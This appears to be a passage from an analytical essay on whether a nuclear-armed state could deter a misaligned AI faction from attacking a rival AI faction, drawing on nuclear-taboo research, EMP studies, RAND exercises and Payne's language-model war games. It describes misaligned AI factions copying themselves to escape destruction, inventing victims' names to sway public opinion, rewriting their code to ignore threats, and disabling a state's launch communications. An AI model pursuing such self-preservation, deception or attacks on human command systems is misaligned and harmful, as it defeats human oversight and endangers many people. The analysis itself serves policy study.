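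The people a guarantee protects may not want it to be very believable. In *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020), Lauren Sukin found that South Koreans who read that the American guarantee was highly credible became more supportive of building their own nuclear weapons. She attributes this to fear that the United States might use nuclear weapons when South Korea did not want it to, and that South Koreans would suffer the consequences.

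A has no frightened public, but it could reach the same conclusion. A strike on B might destroy power stations or factories that A also needs. A might speed up work on its own deterrent if it thought P was too willing to strike, as well as if it thought P would never strike. People living near either faction's data centres would have the most to fear and might oppose the guarantee even if they wanted A to win.

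### Do leaders think like voters?

P's voters cannot launch nuclear weapons, so their opinions matter only if leaders share them or respond to them. It is doubtful that leaders share them. For *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) gave parallel surveys to the American public and to military officers and strategists, and found the professionals significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the professionals. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* also found substantial gaps between British citizens and members of Parliament. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

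Leaders do respond to the public to some extent. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, tested this on British members of Parliament and on American and British government employees who worked on policy. The participants imagined advising their president or prime minister. In one scenario, the leader had warned Iran that any use of chemical weapons would bring a devastating nuclear response. Iran then attacked military bases in the region with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of the leader's troops and 6,100 local civilians. The leader could reply with a few nuclear missiles or many conventional ones. The nuclear option had a better chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause more collateral damage.

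Some participants read that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation, while others read that support was low. In the Iranian scenario, those who read about high support were more willing to recommend the nuclear strike and thought their leader more likely to order it. When the crisis began with a North Korean nuclear attack, public opinion had a clear effect only on the British government employees. The Iranian scenario is more relevant to P, whose leader would also be considering a first strike after an opponent without nuclear weapons had ignored a warning.

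The scenario in which the participants watched someone else's crisis is even more relevant to B. In it, India threatened to use nuclear weapons against Pakistan, and every group found the threat more believable when the Indian public supported it. B could read P's opinion polls, and if they showed strong opposition to a strike for A's sake, B would have good reason to doubt the threat, even if P's leader ignored the polls.

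Sagan and Valentino concluded from the Iran results that public opinion is unlikely to be "a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use in wartime (CISAC, *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*). But voters who support a strike to save American soldiers might not support one to save A. The surveys of professionals also suggest that, even if P's voters demanded a strike, the leader's advisers would be more reluctant than the voters.

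### Would people feel the same about striking machines?

No published poll appears to have measured public support for a nuclear strike on AI systems, and all the experiments above involve human enemies.

The choice of target could make a strike easier to accept. If warheads fell on B's computers in an empty region, there would be few victims to show on television, and Koch and Wells's result suggests that pictures of the aftermath matter. A burst in space might kill nobody directly, although it could damage electrical systems that people depend on. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* describes how the rule that nuclear use is always unacceptable might compete with the argument that a small, precise nuclear weapon could kill fewer people than conventional war. That argument would be unusually strong for a strike on an isolated data centre.

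There would be a good case for a nuclear strike on data centres only if conventional weapons could not destroy them. Data centres are large buildings, and many are above ground, so a conventional missile might destroy one about as well as a nuclear warhead would. In the al-Qaeda experiment, most people rejected the nuclear option when the alternative was equally effective. B could make conventional missiles less effective by moving its machines deep underground, but that would make P's nuclear threat more believable.

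A threat to human survival would probably do more to overcome the taboo than an empty desert would. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over command in Korea in 1951, called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality", but made an exception for retaliation and for the survival of the homeland. In 1996 the World Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons was generally unlawful, but could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. P's leader could appeal to national survival if B threatened to destroy P, but not if only A's survival was at stake, since A is neither a state nor part of P's homeland.

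Other features of the case would make the taboo harder to break. Data centres are often near cities because they need power, network connections and workers. If B's were in a country without nuclear weapons, a strike could also break nuclear states' promises not to use such weapons against members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tannenwald argues that agreements like these increase the number of places where a leader would have to defend a strike.

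P's leader would also have to explain why people should die to protect a misaligned AI. Truman's defenders could say that the bomb saved American soldiers, but saving A's servers would be a much weaker justification. The warning about precedent might also be stronger than usual, because if one government could use nuclear weapons when an AI faction asked for protection, others could do the same for factions that had bribed or deceived them.

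B could help P's opponents make these points. It could publish the names and photographs of people who lived near its data centres before a strike, and of the dead afterwards. It might invent some of the names, but P would struggle to correct them while real people were dying. B could also try to seem harmless. In another experiment, Sukin found that Americans and South Koreans were less supportive of nuclear strikes when an adversary signalled nuclear restraint. B has no nuclear weapons to hold back, but it could promise not to attack hospitals or water supplies and keep that promise while fighting A.

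### Restraint that B expects but P might not show

P's threat can fail even if P's leader would break the taboo, because B may expect the leader to observe it. Tannenwald notes that several non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear-armed ones. China fought American forces in Korea, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. She suggests that the taboo may have made such states more confident that they would not face a nuclear strike. Paul examined the same expectation in an earlier article, *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995), which covers limited wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states. These attackers might also have thought the stakes were too small for a nuclear response, and B would have both reasons to doubt P's threat.

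B could count on the taboo without sharing it, as long as it predicted that people do. Suppose B will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 20%, as before. It thinks attacking A carries a 40% risk of war if P's leader would break the taboo and no risk if the leader would obey it. If B sees a 60% chance that the leader would obey, it puts the overall risk at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and attacks, even if the leader never felt bound by the taboo. To deter B in this example, P must convince it that the leader is more likely than not to break the taboo.

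A leader who wanted to do that would have to attack the norm in public. Eisenhower did so deliberately in 1955 when he compared atomic weapons to bullets. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, he and Dulles had agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They failed, and in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 Eisenhower himself insisted on starting with conventional weapons.

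Talk alone may not change public attitudes much now either. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine, even though the government made nuclear threats and members of the elite called for strikes. P's leader could make many speeches about striking B without reducing the public's doubts.

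If P succeeded in weakening the taboo, other states' nuclear threats would become more believable too. A rival that wanted to protect B could then threaten P's allies and expect to be believed. P's leader would have to accept that danger before knowing whether B believed P's threat.

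## Could a nuclear threat change what an AI faction does?

Even if P's leader was ready to break the nuclear taboo, and B fully expected it, the threat might not protect A. A threat deters only if the target would rather give up the attack than suffer the punishment. When the target is an AI faction, that depends on four conditions: B values something P can destroy, B cannot move or copy it in time, P can tell who attacked, and B responds to threats at all.

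Cold War governments could mostly assume these conditions held. Neither superpower could move or copy its cities, a missile's launch point revealed the attacker, and leaders on both sides wanted to live. None of this is certain when the target is a group of AI systems.

### What P could take from B

Shulman told Patel in 2023 that mutual destruction may deter rogue AI systems much less than it deters people. He said that training constantly creates and deletes instances, the individual running copies of a system, so a system whose goals survive this process probably does not care much whether any one instance survives. It could still achieve its aims if some copies remained with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. Patel compared the instances to worker ants, which will die to save the queen because she passes on their genes.

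Even if Shulman is right about instances, B could still care about the machines that run them, because it would need working computers to fight A. If B lost half its data centres, it could do roughly half as much, however many copies of itself it kept in storage. P would therefore do better to threaten B's ability to act than its existence.

Wars between states often stay limited because each side can hurt the other in similar ways, so a government that spares enemy civilians can hope the enemy will spare its own. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no civilians to threaten, since any system might join the fighting, and perhaps no cities or territory either. In his illustration, two sides that both limit a war each get a payoff of 0.4, and two that fight without limits each get 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing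 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the best choice only for a side that expects its opponent to do the same. Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would struggle to form that expectation if they had no comparable targets to spare.

P's threat requires only that B have something it wants to keep, whether or not P has anything similar. Goldstein, borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, proposes publishing "price lists" that might match each human city to a computing cluster that AI systems would lose for attacking it. P could publish a similar list for A's data centres, showing which of its own sites B would lose for each attack. The list would make clear what counted as an attack, and B might find a threat to one site easier to believe than a threat to all of them. However, B could also use the list to decide which sites to empty first.

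Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, for example in Antarctica. B would have good reason to decline, because the move would make it much easier to threaten. He points out that data centres may currently be inside human cities. Much of the harm from a strike would then fall on people, whose deaths might trouble P's leader more than they would trouble B.

P would also have to guess correctly what B values. Cold War officials could assume that enemy leaders wanted to survive and stay in power. A misaligned system might care mostly about something that a warhead can't destroy, such as proving a theorem. But Goldstein cites a standard argument in AI safety that a system can pursue almost any goal better with more power and resources. B would need computers and electricity even to prove theorems, so P could reasonably threaten those without knowing anything else about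 B's goals.

### Copies and the machines to run them

B could send copies of its software anywhere with a network connection and enough storage. That could make it much harder to deter. In the earlier calculation, B stood to gain 40 or lose 160, so its limit was 20%. If copies and spare sites cut its loss from 160 to 10, the limit becomes

40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

A patron that would lose 500 if A fell and 1,000 in a nuclear war gives way when the risk of nuclear war reaches 50%. It prevailed over B before, but B can now outlast it. To prevail now, P would have to regard A's defeat as more than four-fifths as bad as a nuclear war, whereas one-fifth was enough when B had 160 to lose. The patron that expected B to destroy it after beating A has a limit of 90%, so it would still prevail, but only narrowly.

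B would need less protection than this. Its limit rises above 50% once its loss falls below 40, so it could outlast the first patron once just over three-quarters of what it stood to lose was out of reach.

Whether B could do even that depends mostly on hardware. Shulman gave the main limit on his own argument in the interview with Patel: with current technology, the equipment for rebuilding would have to be very large, because making semiconductors takes a huge supply chain. To avoid this, the AI systems would first have to invent something much better, such as a flexible kind of factory that could make more parts than it lost to decay. He said AI systems could use smaller, scattered chips, but their dependence on large server farms would still be a relative weakness early on.

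The best reason to think that P could hurt B is that B depends on hardware that is hard to move or replace. Even if B had backed up all its code, a stored copy could do nothing until it ran on suitable chips, and B cannot send chips over a network. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and each factory takes years to build. A large data centre also needs power and cooling systems that nobody could relocate during a crisis.

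But threatening some of these targets would do P little good. Destroying a chip factory would do little to B in a war that lasted only weeks, because B could fight with the chips it already had. The factory might also supply A and P's own economy, so B would have reason to doubt that P would destroy it. P could more plausibly threaten B's own data centres and the power stations that served them, but these are also the assets B could most easily spread among smaller sites if it had enough warning.

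B's loss also depends on what A would do after the strike. A faction that faced only humans might wait out a year without most of its machines, then rebuild from copies. B could not safely wait, because A would use the year to seize B's remaining sites and win over B's human partners. If this added 150 to B's loss, the total would return to 160 and B's limit to 20%, even with the copies. Shulman thought that AI systems that were not united could face the same problem as lions. A lion that fights a rival risks death to remove only one of many competitors, and both fighters may end up worse off than the lions that stayed out.

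A faction with rivals should therefore be easier to deter than the single AI that people usually imagine confronting humanity. But this holds only if A or another rival can still exploit B's weakness. If B destroyed A before P's missiles landed and had no other rivals, its loss would fall back to 10. P's threat would then discourage limited attacks but give B a reason to make any attack it did launch as complete as possible.

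A could make copies too. Any technology that let B survive a nuclear strike might also let A survive B's attacks without a patron, so A would be in most danger if B spread out first. P could watch for new data centres on satellite images, but it might not notice B buying old chips and renting space in ordinary buildings. A threat that deterred B one year could fail the next without P's government realising that anything had changed.

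### Could an electromagnetic pulse reach scattered machines?

Goldstein suspects that nuclear weapons may be no more dangerous to AI systems than other weapons. That is plausible for a single data centre, which a conventional missile could wreck. It is less plausible for machines scattered over thousands of kilometres, because a nuclear explosion far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) that can damage electronics across a region.

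*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe: HEMP, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose measures that could in principle work quickly and without other countries' help, and P would also need a measure that met both conditions. Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, is wary of such ideas and told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and suggests that stopping a rogue AI might require disabling large parts of the internet.

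*High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how these explosions produce an electromagnetic pulse. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, which releases a burst of electromagnetic energy. The pulse on the ground is strongest when the explosion is about 75 km up. A higher explosion affects a wider area more weakly and does more harm to satellites, while one between 30 and 50 km does them little harm.

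The most damaging part of the pulse cannot reach beyond the horizon. From 75 km up, the horizon is a little under 1,000 km away, so one explosion could expose at most about 3 million square kilometres, or 2% of the world's land. P would need at least fifty explosions to reach all the world's land, and more in practice because the exposed areas would overlap. HEMP is therefore a poor weapon against a faction spread around the world, but one or two explosions might be enough if B's machines were mostly in one country.

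Even within the exposed area, some machines would survive. CSIS stresses that the damage depends partly on chance. A pulse might destroy one device and spare an identical one a few metres away because the two face slightly different directions. Some machines would fail permanently and others temporarily. Long cables collect a lot of energy, so the pulse could damage the large transformers that supply a data centre even if the chips inside survived.

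If some of an AI's sites survive by luck, that matters more to a government trying to destroy the AI than to one trying to deter it. Suppose B runs on twenty sites, and a pulse has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all twenty is only about 12%, so an attempt to wipe B out would probably fail. But B would lose eighteen sites on average, and that prospect might deter it. B could reduce the expected loss by shielding its buildings and storing spare transformers, though P might be able to observe these preparations.

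The greater problem for protecting A is that P could not aim the pulse at one faction. Any machines A had in the same region would be just as likely to fail, and the people living there would lose electricity. CSIS quotes a US congressional commission's 2008 warning that many people in cities and suburbs might eventually die for lack of basic necessities after such an attack. In Vermeer's scenario, the AI already threatened humanity, so a government might accept terrible harm to stop it. P's leader would be inflicting that harm over a war between two AI factions, so B could reasonably doubt the threat.

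### Who attacked A?

An aggressor that expects to escape blame has little to fear from a threat. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that satellites and nuclear forensics make it very hard to hide who launched a nuclear attack. A sophisticated cyberattack, or a disease that takes a long time to appear, may be much harder to trace. The paper adds that an attacker could use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible.

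American officials and analysts faced this problem in four two-hour exercises that the RAND Corporation ran in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The fifty players, seventeen of them current or former officials, took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. The first half of each exercise was set after a cyberattack that had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The government did not know who had done it.

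The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also favoured more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

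In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Smith and colleagues report suggestions ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also saw cooperation with China as vital. The players wanted to understand the AI's motives, since it had not communicated with them. They asked for ways to attack the AI rather than deter it, and for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

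Four short games are not enough to predict what a real cabinet would do. The exercise's designers also told the players who was responsible, and the players needed to know only that an AI had attacked them. P would have a harder task because it would need to identify the specific attacker, which might be B, a third faction, a rival government, or A itself, staging an attack to bring P into the war.

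Recognising B's software might not settle the question either, because A could have stolen a copy of B and used it to fake an attack, or some of B's members might have acted against the wishes of the rest. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could use cyberattacks to punish members that broke their collective rules, so B might be able to control its own members. But P could not easily check whether B had tried. The RAND players similarly wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

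If B expects to escape blame, the risk it faces falls. Suppose that attacking A would bring a 30% risk of nuclear war if P always identified the attacker. With 160 to lose, B will accept a risk of at most 20%, so it doesn't attack. If P would identify B only half the time, the risk drops to 15% and B attacks.

B may also attack if it expects P to blame it for things it did not do. Keep the 30% risk from attacking, but suppose that B also runs a 15% risk of a mistaken strike if it leaves A alone. The expected results for B are then

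attack: 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 160 = −20

hold back: −0.15 × 160 = −24

B now does better by attacking, even though P's threat is as believable as before. With these numbers, deterrence fails once the risk of a mistaken strike passes 12.5%. A's enemies could therefore undermine the threat by causing false alarms, because each one that nearly led to a strike on B would make restraint look less worthwhile to B. A would have reason to avoid false alarms, unless it wanted P to strike.

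P could reduce the risk of striking the wrong faction by taking longer to examine the evidence. But B could use the delay to move whatever P had threatened to destroy.

### Would B give way?

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that deterrence needs an opponent that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have the incentives or way of making decisions that this requires. Even physical force might stop working once the AI could replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. In a heading, they write only that deterrence "might not make sense", but in the text they claim without qualification that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce such an AI.

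B could probably perceive a threat and weigh its consequences, since planning a campaign against A would require both abilities. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on public discussions of how to counter it, which they compare to giving war plans to an enemy. B might therefore know P's published nuclear doctrine better than most of P's ministers did.

An AI that tries to preserve itself has something to lose, which should make it easier to deter. B would escape the threat by becoming able to replicate and to supply its own computers and energy. Until then, the Los Alamos argument gives little reason to think that B would be beyond deterrence. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power for a similar reason. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less from conflict, so a far stronger system would have little reason to bargain,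 much as people do not bargain with ants. P's threat therefore suits a faction that can understand it but is still too weak to ignore it.

An AI that understands a threat may not give way to it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move and announced what they would do. They then privately chose their actions at the same time, and these could differ from what they had announced. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident.

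Nuclear threats usually failed in these games. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that gave the opponent a chance to respond, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. The figure fell to 18% once a player had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing badly. The threats that succeeded mostly came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

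Payne's games are weak evidence about B. His models played human leaders with armies and territory, not AI systems that could lose their own data centres. Both sides had nuclear weapons, so a model could answer a nuclear threat with one of its own, which B could not do. Every game produced a winner, usually by knockout, so players had little reason to compromise. In the instructions, Payne also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

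The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, in which it was far more willing to escalate. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. He cites Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were more aggressive than human experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. If a model's behaviour changes this much with the story, 25% is not a stable measure of how AI systems respond to threats.

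A rate of 25% may not be low. Downes and Glaser judged that three of the ten nuclear compellent threats they studied had succeeded, although they counted the outcomes of whole crises, not single moves. To know what the threats achieved in Payne's games, we would need to know how often the models backed off without one. The models were also trained on human writing, including a large literature on Cold War strategy, so their choices may reflect how people write about nuclear crises more than what an AI faction would do in one.

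The games show that current models can distinguish a believable threat from an empty one, at least in play. In the open-ended games, opponents treated GPT-5.2's statements as reliable. But it usually held back, so they treated escalation as safe. If B reasoned the same way, it might take P's long record of not using nuclear weapons as evidence that P would hold back again.

B might also refuse to give way as a matter of policy. If it yielded whenever a nuclear state threatened it, other nuclear states would have a reason to threaten it too. B could try to discourage such threats by rewriting its software to ignore them, much as P might hand its launch decision to a machine. P would then gain nothing by threatening B, however much B stood to lose.

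This would help B only if P knew about the change and believed it before making the threat. Otherwise P might threaten B anyway and then carry out the threat, and B would lose data centres that it could have saved by leaving A alone. B could show P its new code, but P could not easily tell whether B was running it.

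## Where would the weapons fall, and how would other nuclear states respond?

People living near B's computers could not ignore a nuclear threat, even if B did. A warhead aimed at B would land in some country or explode above one, and the response of that country and its allies would make up much of D, the damage P expects from a nuclear war. In the running example, P loses 30 if A falls, and B accepts up to a 20% risk of nuclear war. P can outlast B only if D is below 150, because 30 is 20% of 150. Whether D is that low depends largely on where B's computers are.

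Most of the largest known AI supercomputers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the true shares may differ. B could run elsewhere, but if it needed a great deal of computing power, it would find most of it in countries that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

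### Four places where B might be

If B's machines were in P's own territory, a nuclear strike on them would kill P's own citizens. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, is about 50 km from the White House. No foreign government would have much reason to retaliate, but the deaths and contaminated land alone could push D above 150. P could also cut off B's electricity or send in troops, and B would expect P to try that first. A nuclear threat would make sense only if B had seized the site and could hold off P's army, and by then P would be fighting B in its own interest rather than on behalf of another AI faction.

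D would probably be lowest if B were in a non-nuclear state with no nuclear ally. Many possible hosts have one, including Japan and the Netherlands, which are under American protection. Ownership matters too. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which American companies would help run. The Emirates have no nuclear weapons, but a strike on that campus could kill Americans.

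P's threat might work through the host government even if B ignored it. P would then be coercing a human government, which is much more familiar. The host might be able to disconnect B's data centres within hours, but it might not know which machines B was using, or might be too afraid of B to act. The host could also ask another nuclear state for protection, which would raise D again.

If B were in another nuclear state, P would be threatening that state's homeland. Schelling observed that people believe a government will defend its homeland even if it says nothing. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, that nuclear weapons limit how far the states that have them can coerce each other, because pressing a rival on matters such as its territorial integrity risks nuclear escalation. P would be risking that escalation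 over a protégé worth 30. With a D of 1,000, P's limit is 3%, so B would be safest from P's missiles on the territory of P's strongest rival.

P might find a strike in space easier to order than one on a city, because no people would be nearby, but D could still be large. B has little to lose in space at present, although Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an advanced Nvidia chip in November 2025. P might also explode a weapon above the atmosphere to damage machines on the ground. Either kind of strike would harm other countries' satellites. In the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Britain's first. Today some of the satellites at risk track missiles, and a government that suddenly lost them might think that P was about to attack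 it.

### How a strike on machines could look like an attack on a state

Early-warning systems detect a launch and estimate where the missile is going, but they cannot show why P fired it. American land-based missiles heading for China would cross Russia, so Russian officers would have only minutes to decide whether Russia was the target. P could avoid that path by launching from a submarine, but the host of B's data centres would still see a missile approaching. If the data centres were near its capital or a military headquarters, the host could not safely assume that P was aiming only at them.

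Telling other governments about a launch in advance does not always prevent a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile, and the alert reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

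Under published nuclear doctrines, a strike by P could draw a nuclear response. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or an ally's. A missile P fired at either would meet that condition before it landed, whatever it was carrying. The doctrine also allows nuclear use in response to attacks on important state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A data centre that ran B's software alongside Russian military networks might count as such a site.

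China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise would not restrain it after a nuclear strike on its soil. It should make nuclear retaliation less likely if P used a conventional missile, although Chinese leaders might not feel bound by it if the missile threatened their nuclear forces. P would therefore have a strong reason to use conventional weapons against any data centre in China, and B would have another reason to doubt the nuclear threat.

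The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, published before Trump returned to office, is vaguer, saying that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. A nuclear strike on a data centre in Virginia or Japan would almost certainly count as such a circumstance. The review also repeats the American promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would rule out an American nuclear strike on B in most non-nuclear states.

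None of these three doctrines makes an exception for strikes aimed at machines. North Korea's position is more dangerous. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute quotes a 2022 statement that North Korea would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. North Korea might see a strike on a nearby data centre, or one of B's own cyberattacks, as such an attack.

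Governments sometimes respond to attacks of this kind without using nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure connected to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, though India's air force denied hitting a suspected storage site at Kirana Hills. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But India had used conventional weapons, and both governments had reasons to stop, so Pakistan's restraint is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a nuclear explosion on its soil.

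### When B has a patron too

Suppose a second nuclear state, Q, promises to retaliate against P if P strikes B. D then returns to about 1,000 even if B's machines are in a remote desert, and P's limit falls back to 3%. Q's promise is also extended deterrence and has the same weaknesses as P's. Q may care little about B, and its voters may find a war over misaligned AI systems just as absurd.

The two patrons might then stay out of the fighting, or help their factions only by supplying chips, electricity and air defences. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that proxy wars between nuclear powers usually work this way. They say the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over Ukraine because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk Russian retaliation. In general, they write, nuclear powers neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons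 in such wars, and the side with the stronger non-nuclear forces can expect to win.

The historical record supports the claim about nuclear use better than the claim about nuclear threats, because the American alert of 1973 and Russia's many statements about Ukraine were both nuclear signals in wars involving another power's protégé. Still, the broader point counts against P. If the United States could not make a believable nuclear threat for Ukraine, P could hardly expect to make one for A.

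Q's involvement could also make P less willing to give way, because retreating would mean backing down in front of its main rival as well as abandoning A. Like a public promise to defend A, this could raise P's limit enough to outlast B. Q might refuse to give way for the same reason. By finding a patron for protection, B would then have made P's threat more believable, and both states would be risking a nuclear war over something neither had cared much about at first.

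Cold War governments worried about client states that were more willing to take risks than they were. In October 1962, Fidel Castro expected an American invasion and urged Khrushchev to respond to one with a nuclear strike on the United States. Khrushchev was alarmed and ended the crisis without consulting him. The United States had earlier taken precautions with Chiang Kai-shek's government, which agreed in letters exchanged alongside their 1954 defence treaty not to use force from the territory it held without American consent, except in emergency self-defence.

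P could demand a similar promise from A, and Q from B, but these promises would be harder to enforce. An army preparing to cross the Taiwan Strait would have been visible for weeks, and Washington controlled many of the supplies it would have needed. A cyberattack by A might be over before P knew about it, and Q might assume that P had approved it. Each patron would then have to explain its faction's actions to the other.

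### Disabling P's forces first

B could also try to stop P from carrying out the threat. It might not have to destroy any weapons, because blocking the launch order for a few days could give it time to defeat A and move its machines.

Suppose B will accept up to a 20% risk of a nuclear strike, and attacking A while leaving P alone brings a 30% risk. B considers attacking P's command system first. If that attack works, P cannot strike, but if it fails, P is so alarmed that the risk rises to 80%. The overall risk is then 80% multiplied by the chance of failure, and B will accept that risk only if the attack on the command system has at least a 75% chance of success.

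A government considering a surprise attack on another nuclear state would probably want much better odds than a one-in-four chance of failure. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic for the attacker. B might accept that risk because it has no cities of its own. But it would be attacking P, a nuclear state, directly, which would give P a reason to fight back regardless of A.

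P might strike before B could disable P's forces. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains this danger between states as a commitment problem. If one state is about to gain an overwhelming weapon and cannot credibly promise not to use it, its rival may prefer to fight now, even though a deal would leave both better off. The essay does not consider war started by misaligned AI systems, but the same reasoning applies if B cannot convince P that it will leave P's forces alone.

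The pressure on P to strike early would depend on why it was protecting A. Suppose P would lose 100 by striking now but would end the danger from B. If P would lose only 30 from A's fall, it would rather let A fall. If P would lose 900, because it expects B to destroy it next, it would strike once it saw more than an 11% chance of losing that 900 by waiting. The patrons with the most believable threats are therefore also the most likely to strike early. If B expects this, it has less reason to leave A alone.

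### Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear state?

How much P should worry depends partly on whether AI can overcome a nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib describe Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure this would work. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple technology, and they are not connected to networks that an attacker could hack directly. Submarines can hide in a vast ocean, and seawater limits what sensors can detect. But Goldstein and Salib think advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

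Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani are also doubtful. Lalwani told Rodriguez that a state could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's weapons, disabling the command networks or building strong enough missile defences. AI might help with each, for example by finding mobile launchers in satellite images that human analysts have no time to examine. But defenders could use decoys, jam sensors or move their launchers faster. Nobody could fully test such an attack, so a leader would have to gamble on a system that had never worked in practice.

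The Modern War Institute article predicts that AI will speed up the old contest between hiding and finding weapons without settling it. AI could help the defender create false signals and help the attacker see through them. The resulting uncertainty might encourage arms races but also make governments more cautious about attacking first.

These arguments are strongest against the idea that one state could destroy another's arsenal, which B probably could not do. They give less reason to rule out a successful cyberattack on P's communications. Rodriguez's summary of the interview describes cyberattacks as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response. But P would have more time than a state already under nuclear attack. If B cut P's communications for two days, P could repair them or send orders another way and strike on the third day, provided it still wanted to protect whatever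 was left of A.

The danger could also change quickly. Winter-Levy argues that vulnerability depends on whether AI improves faster than states adapt. Fast enough improvement could open what he calls windows of vulnerability, and a breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence might be very hard for the threatened state to detect. P might therefore strike early because it feared a capability B did not have, or fail to notice a capability B did have.

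P could protect its ability to retaliate by delegating or automating the launch, though Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. These measures might make B less willing to attack P, but they would not help A if B didn't interfere with P's communications.

### What a hotline could do

Direct communication can prevent a military move from looking like an attack, but only if the other side answers and believes the caller. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the 1967 war, the United States sent aircraft to help it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain their purpose to the Soviet leadership. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

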